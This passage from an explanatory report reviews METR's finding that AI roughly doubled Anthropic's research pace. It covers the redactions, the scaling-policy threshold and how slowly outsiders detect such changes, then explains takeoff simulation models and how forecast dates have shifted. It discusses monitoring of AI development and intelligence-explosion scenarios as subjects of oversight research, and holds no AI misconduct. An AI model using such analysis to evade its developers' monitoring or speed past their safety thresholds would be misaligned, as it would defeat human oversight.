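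The main measurement comes from AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index. Todd would watch it more closely than Epoch AI's index for the start of a feedback loop. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The new trend is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. Both are close to the numbers in the illustration above.

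METR also gives an overall judgement that takes into account the evidence Anthropic redacted. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. They disagreed among themselves, and they had reasons to expect no clear acceleration. Research usually has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so progress could speed up this much only if some other input grew remarkably fast.

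The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 also understates the uncertainty, because it comes from only one way of analysing the scores. Lorica reports that other methods gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Lorica also reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate for that period was 20 points a year instead of 15, then 29 points a year is an acceleration of only 1.45 times. The estimated acceleration is lower when other companies' models are included, which could mean that Anthropic's baseline was low or that Anthropic sped up more than its competitors. Neither Epoch AI's public index nor OpenAI's internal version has shown a comparable doubling over the past year. Epoch's index depends more on mathematics and doesn't cover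 Anthropic's unreleased models, so it doesn't refute METR's result, but it does make an industry-wide doubling less likely.

### A jump or a faster rate

In 2026 Anthropic added Mythos, a model family above Opus, previously its largest. A larger model can raise the best score at once without speeding up later progress. One could therefore argue from the public models alone that Mythos brought a single jump and the growth rate never changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says he had always doubted this argument but accepts that it was a valid reading of the public scores.

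The unreleased models make it much harder to defend the view that the growth rate stayed the same after Mythos. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three are better than any model the public has seen. Their scores should have been lower if the growth rate had not changed.

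That rules out a jump alone, but not a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the scores quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because only the faster slope would continue. Over the next year, a slope 1.63 times the earlier one would add about 25 points, and a slope 1.9 times the earlier one would add 29.

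dprkay also noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and suspects that each pair shares one pre-trained model. The scores within a pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points. If dprkay is right, the extra models add less information than their number suggests. In the illustration above, two scores from the same underlying model could leave the forecaster with little more than three independent releases instead of four.

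Anthropic had published estimates of its own before METR's report, in the system cards that accompany its models and describe how it tested them. Mowshowitz cites a figure of at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, and one of about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model. The estimates side by side are:

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
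| System card, Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 | Anthropic's estimate, September 2026 |
| System card, Haiku | about 1.7 | Anthropic's estimate, before the newest internal models |
| METR, main fit | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | AECI, with unreleased models |
| METR, other methods | 1.1–2.9 | Different analyses of the benchmarks |
| METR, more companies | 1.4 | Other companies' models included |
| dprkay | 1.63 | Slope after a jump at Mythos |
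| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3–3) | Well-specified tasks, all evidence |

The newer estimates use more models and all fall within METR's interval, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 over a few weeks is not evidence that progress sped up further in that time. But almost every estimate in the table is well above 1, so the evidence for some acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for a doubling.

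### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A break in AECI shows that something changed, but not why. METR is confident that training compute is not the cause, because its growth did not speed up in a way that could account for the faster progress. Rodriguez says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes were probably more important in late 2025. One simple reading is that Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times its old rate and AI supplied 80% of the increase. Without AI's help, the pace would then be about 1.2 times the old rate. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate is redacted, so outsiders can check only whether it is plausible.

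In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates in three steps how much faster researchers would have to be. She works at METR but did not contribute to the report or see the redacted evidence.

Capability growth comes from training compute and better software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra growth. For capability to grow twice as fast, software must improve three times as fast if it used to supply half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to supply two-thirds. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

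Better software comes from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need chips. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, the pace of research rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must do 4 to 9 times as much work to make research two to three times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, AI must be speeding up researchers about tenfold.

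Anthropic's employees give a similar figure. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, those who used the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is twice what employees had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but it is weak evidence. She stresses that the tenfold figure could plausibly be much higher or lower. The square root also depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, which would not be enough if software had to improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast. So if METR is right about both the doubling and AI's share of it, a shortage of chips for experiments limits research less than that example implies.

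### Self-reports and experiments

The 12-fold figure is much less useful because people judge their own productivity inaccurately. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

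An error of that size would lower 12 to 8, which is still a large gain. But the trial tested early-2025 tools, and nobody knows whether people misjudge a large speed-up by the same factor as a small slowdown. Anthropic's figures also come from people who had chosen to use its best model, and who may benefit most from it.

In February, METR (2026) described newer data it had collected on developers. The experiment had become harder to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. If they hold back the tasks on which AI helps them most, a trial underestimates its benefit. These problems have made the method less useful for correcting self-reports than it was in 2025, while the claims have grown.

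In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR said that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research a lot before automating all of it. By November, METR counted the surveys and interviews as support for a doubling but still warned that they were hard to interpret.

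Records of what engineers produce don't depend on memory, but they can overstate gains in productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, published just before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

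These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. More code per day doesn't mean proportionally more finished engineering, engineering is only part of research, and research is only one source of capability growth. A company could merge eight times as much code and improve its models only slightly faster. The AECI trend is better evidence of an acceleration than any of the productivity figures because it measures capability growth directly, but the productivity figures are still needed to estimate AI's share of the acceleration.

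Employees told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people rather than working autonomously, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Evidence of autonomous work would be easier to interpret than self-reports, because nobody would have to guess how long a person would have taken with help.

### Progress on tasks that are easy to check

AECI consists mainly of tasks with clear answers that a computer or a language model can grade. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast on the index without improving twice as fast at choosing a research direction, where success may take months to become clear.

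METR's 20 November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included some work of this kind, and models did poorly at designing new evaluations. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short, and said a fuller understanding would require much more work.

Naam found slow growth in OpenAI's success on real research tasks, but he used little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable figures. His argument and METR's finding can therefore both be right. Anthropic may have sped up more than OpenAI, or both companies' models may be improving faster on benchmarks than on real work. Outsiders could tell which explanation is correct if Anthropic published success rates for its own research tasks by task length, as OpenAI does.

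METR also lists three reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, further automation could increase the pace, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### What the redactions cover

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could state its conclusions freely and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. It concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. The redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another group that saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

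The redactions make the conclusions about the acceleration's cause and future harder to check than the measured acceleration itself. Readers can redraw the chart of AECI scores, as dprkay did, but they can't check the 80% attributed to AI or METR's finding on bottlenecks in the same way. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It also says its view of several bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detail, so further detail might have changed it again.

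Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety commitments, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that an explanation of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said that the exact size of the effect was hard to determine.

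His argument is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from everyone outside the company. Critics have asked for at least the US Congress to see the full report, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. A second group of reviewers bound to secrecy could also test METR's reasoning without revealing the details to competitors.

### A threshold of exactly two

The difference between a speed-up of 1.9 and one of 2 matters at Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra writes that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. Rodriguez explains that by then Anthropic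 plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

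No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from the threshold of 2, and the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes values well below and well above it. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic later wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that it already has.

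The wording of the threshold adds to the disagreement. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compares it with the average over a period that may have been slow. A company that wants a warning early enough to act on could set the threshold at the point where a doubling of the pace is plausible, instead of waiting for the central estimate to reach a doubling.

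### How late outsiders find out

METR published its result 13 months after the growth rate changed. In that time, Anthropic, at 1.9 times its old pace, made progress that would previously have taken about two years. The illustration at the start of this section suggests that someone with all the scores could have detected a doubling in roughly half of the 13 months, and that the rest of the delay had other causes.

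Outsiders usually see a model's scores only when the company releases the model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026. The newest models in METR's analysis were still unreleased when the report came out, and without them it was harder to distinguish a faster rate from a jump. The assessment then took 11 weeks, and METR published it a week later.

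A much sharper acceleration would be easier to detect. If the index in the illustration went from 15 points a year to 150, two releases two months apart would be enough to put the change at eight standard errors. But the faster pace would not shorten negotiations over access, interviews or a review of what to redact. During an 11-week assessment, AI would progress as much as it previously did in about two years. Most of the remaining delay would then be institutional, and it would matter most in a fast takeoff.

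Deliberate pauses will make the trend harder to interpret. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can confirm that the pause happened. If AECI growth slows in 2027, outsiders will need to know whether Anthropic slowed down on purpose or the contribution from AI research has weakened.

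McCandlish has promised a report in which Anthropic analyzes its own pace, including where the company stands relative to its policy. Anthropic has also committed to hosting outside evaluators permanently, which could shorten the delay more than another one-off report would. Evaluators who saw each internal model's scores as soon as training ended would not have to wait for a release or negotiate access again. The public would still learn the results only when Anthropic allowed the evaluators to publish them.

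## How takeoff simulation models work

Even a well-measured acceleration, such as the one at Anthropic, is a poor guide to later years, because the future pace depends on how much more of the research AI takes over. Forecasters therefore simulate the whole feedback loop in steps. In each step, computing power and research staff grow, better AI takes over a larger share of research tasks, and research speeds up. The next step starts from those results. Because the inputs are uncertain, forecasters usually run the simulation thousands of times with different values and report the spread of results, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

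### One cycle worked by hand

Most takeoff models have dozens of parameters. Thomas Kwa's, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight, so it is small enough to work through by hand. It extends the growth formula used earlier for research feedback:

growth rate of S = c · (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and C is computing power. An automated task never holds up research in this model, so people work only on the remaining share, 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra people and extra computing power help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The automated share rises along a logistic curve as effective compute grows, so its odds follow a simple power law:

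f/(1 − f) = k · (C · S)^v

Suppose that in January 2026 AI has automated a third of the tasks and software efficiency is growing fivefold a year. Each year, the number of staff doubles and computing power grows 2.6-fold. Let α be 0.2, ζ 0.7, β 0.6 and v one third. All these values are within Kwa's ranges.

After a year, effective compute has grown 13-fold (5 × 2.6). The odds that AI can do a given task rise by the cube root of 13, or 2.35, which takes the automated share from 33% to 54%. Twice as many people now work on 46% of the tasks instead of 67%, so each remaining task gets 2.9 times as much human labour. With α at 0.2, that raises research output by only 24%. The extra computing power raises it by 95%. But after a fivefold gain in efficiency, further gains are 2.6 times as hard to find. The growth rate therefore changes by a factor of 1.24 × 1.95 / 2.63, or 0.92, and efficiency now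 grows 4.4-fold a year instead of fivefold. The next cycle starts from there:

| Start of year | Software efficiency | Tasks automated | Yearly growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 33% | 5.0× |
| 2027 | 5 | 54% | 4.4× |
| 2028 | 22 | 73% | 4.5× |
| 2029 | 100 | 86% | 4.8× |

A computer would use steps much shorter than a year. If AI's share had stayed at a third, efficiency would have risen 76-fold by 2029 instead of 100-fold, and its growth would have slowed to 3.8-fold a year. In this example, automation keeps progress from slowing but doesn't start a takeoff.

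Kwa chose conservative assumptions. In his model, AI never fully automates the research and never becomes better than people at choosing what to research, so software growth can't keep accelerating unless the inputs also keep accelerating. His median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032. In most runs, software efficiency is between a thousand and ten million times its present level by 2035.

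### Davidson's model and GATE

Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy covers hardware and the wider economy as well as software. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent. At each step, the model converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can automate, then calculates how quickly the three quantities grow.

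The conversion depends on Davidson's best guesses that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI that can do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP and training AI that can do 20% of them would take 10^32. Effective compute would therefore have to grow 10,000-fold between those two levels, although Davidson considers anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible. Extrapolating from the relationship between brain size and IQ in humans suggests a gap of about 100-fold, while the difference in ability between GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggests about 100,000-fold.

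Modelers use data on past research spending to estimate how quickly investment turns into progress. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar, and the figure for software is about 1.25. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it can automate about 6% of the economy's tasks, and that investment then grows faster.

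Automation then raises output, but the tasks that people still have to do limit the gain. With Davidson's preferred value for the strength of this bottleneck, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³, so automating half of them multiplies output by between two and eight.

Davidson built up the estimate in stages, which makes it possible to see how much each part contributes:

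| Version of the calculation | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI helping research and the economy | 5 years |
| Median of the simulations, allowing for a smaller gap | 4 years |
| The same, if AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

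AI's own contribution cuts the time by more than half, but the most important input is the amount of compute needed for full automation. When Davidson lowered the median estimate of that amount from about 10^36 FLOP to 10^31, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median takeoff from 20% to 100% automation shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

The gap between the two levels is the next most important input. If the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a wider gap means that AI can do 20% of the tasks earlier. The takeoff then lasts longer but ends sooner, because the weaker AI has more time to help.

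Scott Alexander, who reviewed the model for Astral Codex Ten, tried other settings in its interactive version. Most changes moved the date without removing the explosion. It disappeared if extra researchers working in parallel added almost nothing, or if the tasks AI couldn't do held up everything else. It also disappeared under the "conservative" preset, even when he reset those two inputs to their normal values. In 2023, Alexander already thought Davidson's guess that investors would wake up to AI around 2034 was far too late.

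Davidson's model uses investment growth rates that he chose in advance. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates investment within the model and accounts for the cost of adjusting it. Users can therefore change a policy or an assumption about AI and see how investment, automation and economic growth respond together.

As Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) point out in *Takeoff Forecast*, GATE pays for software research out of world output and doesn't let better software feed directly into more research. Its takeoffs are therefore gentler than those in Davidson's model, although full automation comes slightly earlier. GATE's default settings also limit software efficiency to 10,000 times its present level, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low. Davidson's defaults allow a trillionfold gain. Neither model is meant to predict what happens near or after full automation.

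### Milestones in the AI 2027 forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario covers the period that the economic models handle worst. It starts with the superhuman coder, which the scenario assumes will arrive in March 2027, and ends with superintelligence, an AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. The two milestones in between are the Superhuman AI Researcher and then the "superintelligent AI researcher", whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice the gap between that researcher and the median one.

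For each step, they estimate how long people would need without AI's help and with no growth in training compute. They also estimate a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up software research, at both ends of the step. If people would need H years and the multiplier rises exponentially from m₁ to m₂ as the work advances, the calendar time is

T = (H/m₁) · (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

Putting their central estimates into this formula gives:

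| Step | Years without AI | Progress multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

In the calculation, research that would take humans 118 years is done in about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives a median time of about a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence.

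The simulation's most important assumption is that the multipliers rise. If the multiplier stopped at 25, the last two steps would take 4.6 years instead of less than six months. The simulation treats the multipliers as known and varies only the human-only times. Even so, its 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

Most of the multipliers come from guesses and small surveys. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much faster research would go if AIs concentrated chips on the most urgent project, ran smaller experiments, wasted less compute and tested more variables at once. They then reduced the estimate slightly because identical AIs share blind spots. Multiplying these factors together gave 5.8, and they settled on 5.

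The tenfold rise from 25 to 250 is based on a survey of eight of the forecasters' acquaintances who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that research would go 3.25 times as fast if everyone chose experiments as well as the best researcher rather than the median one. Two such jumps multiply the pace by about ten. If the answer had been 2, the multiplier would have reached only 100, and the whole period would have taken between 14 and 15 months. The median forecast is thus less sensitive to this survey than the small sample might suggest, but it depends heavily on the assumption that AI keeps improving in the same way far above the human range.

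Professional forecasters the team consulted expected slower progress, estimating one year for the second step, compared with 0.3 years in the simulation. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They consider this unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

### Coding, judgement and takeoff in the AI Futures Model

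The AI Futures Project replaced that forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which covers both the timing of automated coding and the takeoff that follows. In the first of its three stages, AI automates coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. It then catches up with the best people in research judgement, which the team calls "research taste", until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the last stage, AI does all the research and continues towards superintelligence.

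At each step, the model calculates effective compute and uses it to estimate AI's coding ability and research judgement. Coding labour and chips determine how many experiments the company can run. Neither can fully replace the other, so a shortage of chips limits the benefit of automated coding. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by the judgement used to choose and interpret them. That effort raises software efficiency, which gets harder to improve as it grows. The higher efficiency then raises effective compute for the next step.

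Once AI does all the research, its judgement could keep progress accelerating even without more chips or better coding. This happens if

m > β

where m is the number of times judgement doubles when effective compute doubles once, and β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, judgement alone isn't enough, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of his simulations the doublings get faster. The model can still reach superintelligence quickly in other runs because chips keep accumulating.

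Very little evidence exists about judgement above the human level. The model assumes that a researcher in the top 0.1% is 3.7 times as good as the median at choosing experiments, and extends this relationship upwards. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would be about 45 times as good. No human has been that far above the median, so data on people can't test that estimate.

The length of the takeoff from Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how fast AI's judgement improves as effective compute grows. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that the takeoff lasts less than a year and a 43% chance that it lasts less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60% because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and the possibility that researchers will turn to work that needs fewer experiments. These changes are reasonable, but the final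 forecast still depends partly on his intuition, even though the model has 33 parameters.

A revision in August 2026 lowered the model's probability of the fastest takeoffs. Lifland and colleagues explain that the model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software.

### When coding is automated

The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires. The original version estimated this by extending METR's time horizons to a level that might correspond to automated coding, if such a level exists. Changing only the input for how much easier each successive doubling of the horizon gets could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's note, which is why Kwa left time horizons out of his own model.

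In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other methods. The one they prefer starts from coding speed-up, or how many times as fast engineers work with AI as without it. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track the speed-up minus 1 and assume it doubles at a constant rate:

waiting time = D · log₂((U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

U₀ is the present speed-up, U* is the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. This means 4.2 doublings, and the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The other rows change one input at a time:

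| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up is 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Present speed-up is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required speed-up is 32 | September 2028 |

The 1.04 figure comes from METR's experiments with developers, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. The 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic employees. Lifland and his co-authors accept that the employees probably exaggerate, but argue that the doubling time is still informative unless the exaggeration has grown. This holds only if everyone exaggerates the gain over normal speed by the same proportion. If engineers instead always overstated their total speed by half, they would report a real rise from 1.1 to 2 as a rise from 1.65 to 3. The gain would appear to have doubled 1.6 times instead of 3.3 times, making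 progress look slower than it was.

The third method uses AI revenue. In the simplest version, from December 2025, the team started with revenue of about $20 billion a year for the leading companies and assumed it would grow 4.1× a year, reaching $100 trillion around the end of 2031. This projection assumes that revenue tracks the abilities that matter for automation and that its growth doesn't slow, although earlier fast-growing technology industries all eventually levelled off. Revenue is much easier to measure than coding speed-up, but nobody knows how much revenue corresponds to automated coding.

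All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because each method estimates only the compute requirement, and the same model then projects when developers will meet it. The three co-authors each weighted the methods and adjusted for other considerations, and their median dates ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

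### Forethought's simulation of a software explosion

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts at the moment when AI can fully automate AI research and doesn't cover when that will happen. Its model is much smaller than the others. Its inputs are the initial speed-up of software progress, the returns to research (r), the distance to the limits of software efficiency, and how much researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

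The growth formula from the section on dates shows how the main inputs interact. Suppose that software efficiency would grow threefold a year without automation, and set β to 1. The table gives the initial speed-up needed to produce two different gains within a year, if software is nowhere near its limits:

| r | Speed-up needed for a 1,000-fold gain | Speed-up needed for a 10-billion-fold gain |
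|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 21× | about 3,000× |
| 1 | 6.3× | 21× |
| 1.4 | 2.1× | 2.3× |

When r is 1.4, the larger gain requires only slightly more initial speed-up than the smaller one, because the later doublings take almost no time. How far software is from its limits then matters far more than the initial speed-up. When r is 0.7, an enormous gain within a year is practically impossible at any plausible initial speed-up.

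Forethought estimates a probability of about 60% that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the recent yearly gain from software and chips combined, although the simulated gain comes only from software. Davidson estimates that three years of such progress is roughly a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold gain in effective compute, so ten years would be at least a 10-billion-fold gain. GATE's default limit of 10,000 would rule out a gain that large, so the two models differ in their starting assumptions about how big an explosion can be.

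Modelers also have to translate a gain in effective compute into research capacity, and this step is at least as uncertain as the simulation itself. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold increase might turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superintelligent researchers thinking at 120 times human speed.

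### Detail and false precision

Someone building a model with many inputs has many opportunities to reach the expected answer. Davidson's model has 16 main parameters and about 50 additional ones. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suspects that forecasters reconsider their inputs when they get an absurd result but stop when they get a plausible one. They could do this without being dishonest, and it would make their models agree with current opinion whether or not the models were right. He was less suspicious of Davidson's three-year estimate for the length of the takeoff, because there was no common view for it to match and the figure sounded rather strange.

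A critic commenting on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objects that the paper spends 40 pages and a Monte Carlo simulation on crude guesses without stressing enough how crude they are. The reply was that the function and its parameters are simple. The paper does call itself a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and expresses little confidence in its specific numbers. But the critic is right about the likely effect, because figures such as 60% and 20% are easier to remember and repeat than the warning.

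Detail can also make an estimate worse. When Kokotajlo and Lifland split the effect of a Superhuman AI Researcher into separate factors and multiplied them, they got a progress multiplier of 417. They thought this was too high and adopted 25, which was close to the results of two methods that relied more on surveys. In an earlier survey, five current and former employees of AI companies estimated individual benefits that multiplied to a speed-up of about 14 on average, but when asked directly about the total, they said about 5. Multiplying many estimates compounds any optimism in them and can count the same benefit more than once.

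The best defense of explicit models is that people can find and fix errors in them, which they can't do with a hunch. Peter Johnson and titotal could correct the *AI 2027* timelines model because its code was public. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where readers can enter their own inputs into Davidson's model, so someone who rejects an assumption can see how much it affects the results.

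A Monte Carlo simulation varies a model's inputs but keeps its equations fixed, so it addresses the objection that the input values are arbitrary but doesn't account for the possibility that the equations may be wrong. To allow for that possibility, Davidson added about ten percentage points to the probability that takeoff, measured from 20% to 100% automation, would take less than a year. This was mostly to account for sudden jumps in capability that the equations can't produce.

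Building a simpler model with a different structure is a better test. Kwa did this in a note for METR and found the AI Futures Model's conclusions "fairly robust to simplifications". Slower automation and a faster rise in the difficulty of finding new ideas delayed his 99% milestone most, while the other parameters had modest effects. He thinks any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

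But his model predicts only when AI will automate research. It leaves out superhuman research judgement, which drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model, so it doesn't test those takeoffs. Both models, like Davidson's and Forethought's, use the same basic equation for software progress. If that equation fails when AI does most of the research, all of these models could be wrong in the same way.

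Kwa wanted to test his model on pre-2026 data but considers this unfeasible because AI automated so little research before 2025. METR's later assessment of Anthropic is one of the first chances to compare the models with events. In the worked example above, software progress never exceeds its January 2026 rate before 2029. If METR is right that Anthropic's overall pace has roughly doubled and that AI caused most of the increase, assumptions like those in the example may be too cautious, at least for Anthropic. The comparison is rough because the fivefold starting rate may already include part of the acceleration.

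## How forecasts of dates have fared

Since April 2025, the AI Futures Project has published dates from several versions of its models and explained why it changed them. The dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, and by November 2026 they were back near where they started.

### One team's dates over nineteen months

*AI 2027* sets the intelligence explosion a year earlier than co-author Kokotajlo's median forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario, but they kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year. Scott Alexander, another co-author, suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, which leaves about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

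The table lists the milestones separately. The superhuman coder is somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work.

| Milestone | Forecaster | April 2025 | Around January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo | 2028 | – | – | – | – |
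| Superhuman coder | Lifland | 2030 | – | – | – | – |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | – | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | – |
| Automated Coder | Lifland | – | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | – |
| Automated Coder | Halstead | – | – | – | January 2029 | – |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | – | – | – | End of 2028 | 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland | – | – | – | About 2030 | 2027 |
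| TED-AI | Lifland | 2031 | 2035 | About mid-2033 | – | – |

Lifland moved his TED-AI date to 2033 in July 2025, after critics found errors in the old model and METR found that AI had slowed experienced programmers down. He then moved it to 2035 because of the new model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the earlier models had. Much of the delay came from lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating coding.

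Newspapers reported this as a retreat from 2027, but AI Futures Project wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the coverage contained substantial errors. Some articles had compared the team's old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerates the delay because a long tail of late dates makes the median later than the most likely year. Others attributed the website's default results to Kokotajlo, although those results used Lifland's inputs. The defaults were May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, as 一色 (2026) reported to Japanese readers in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*.

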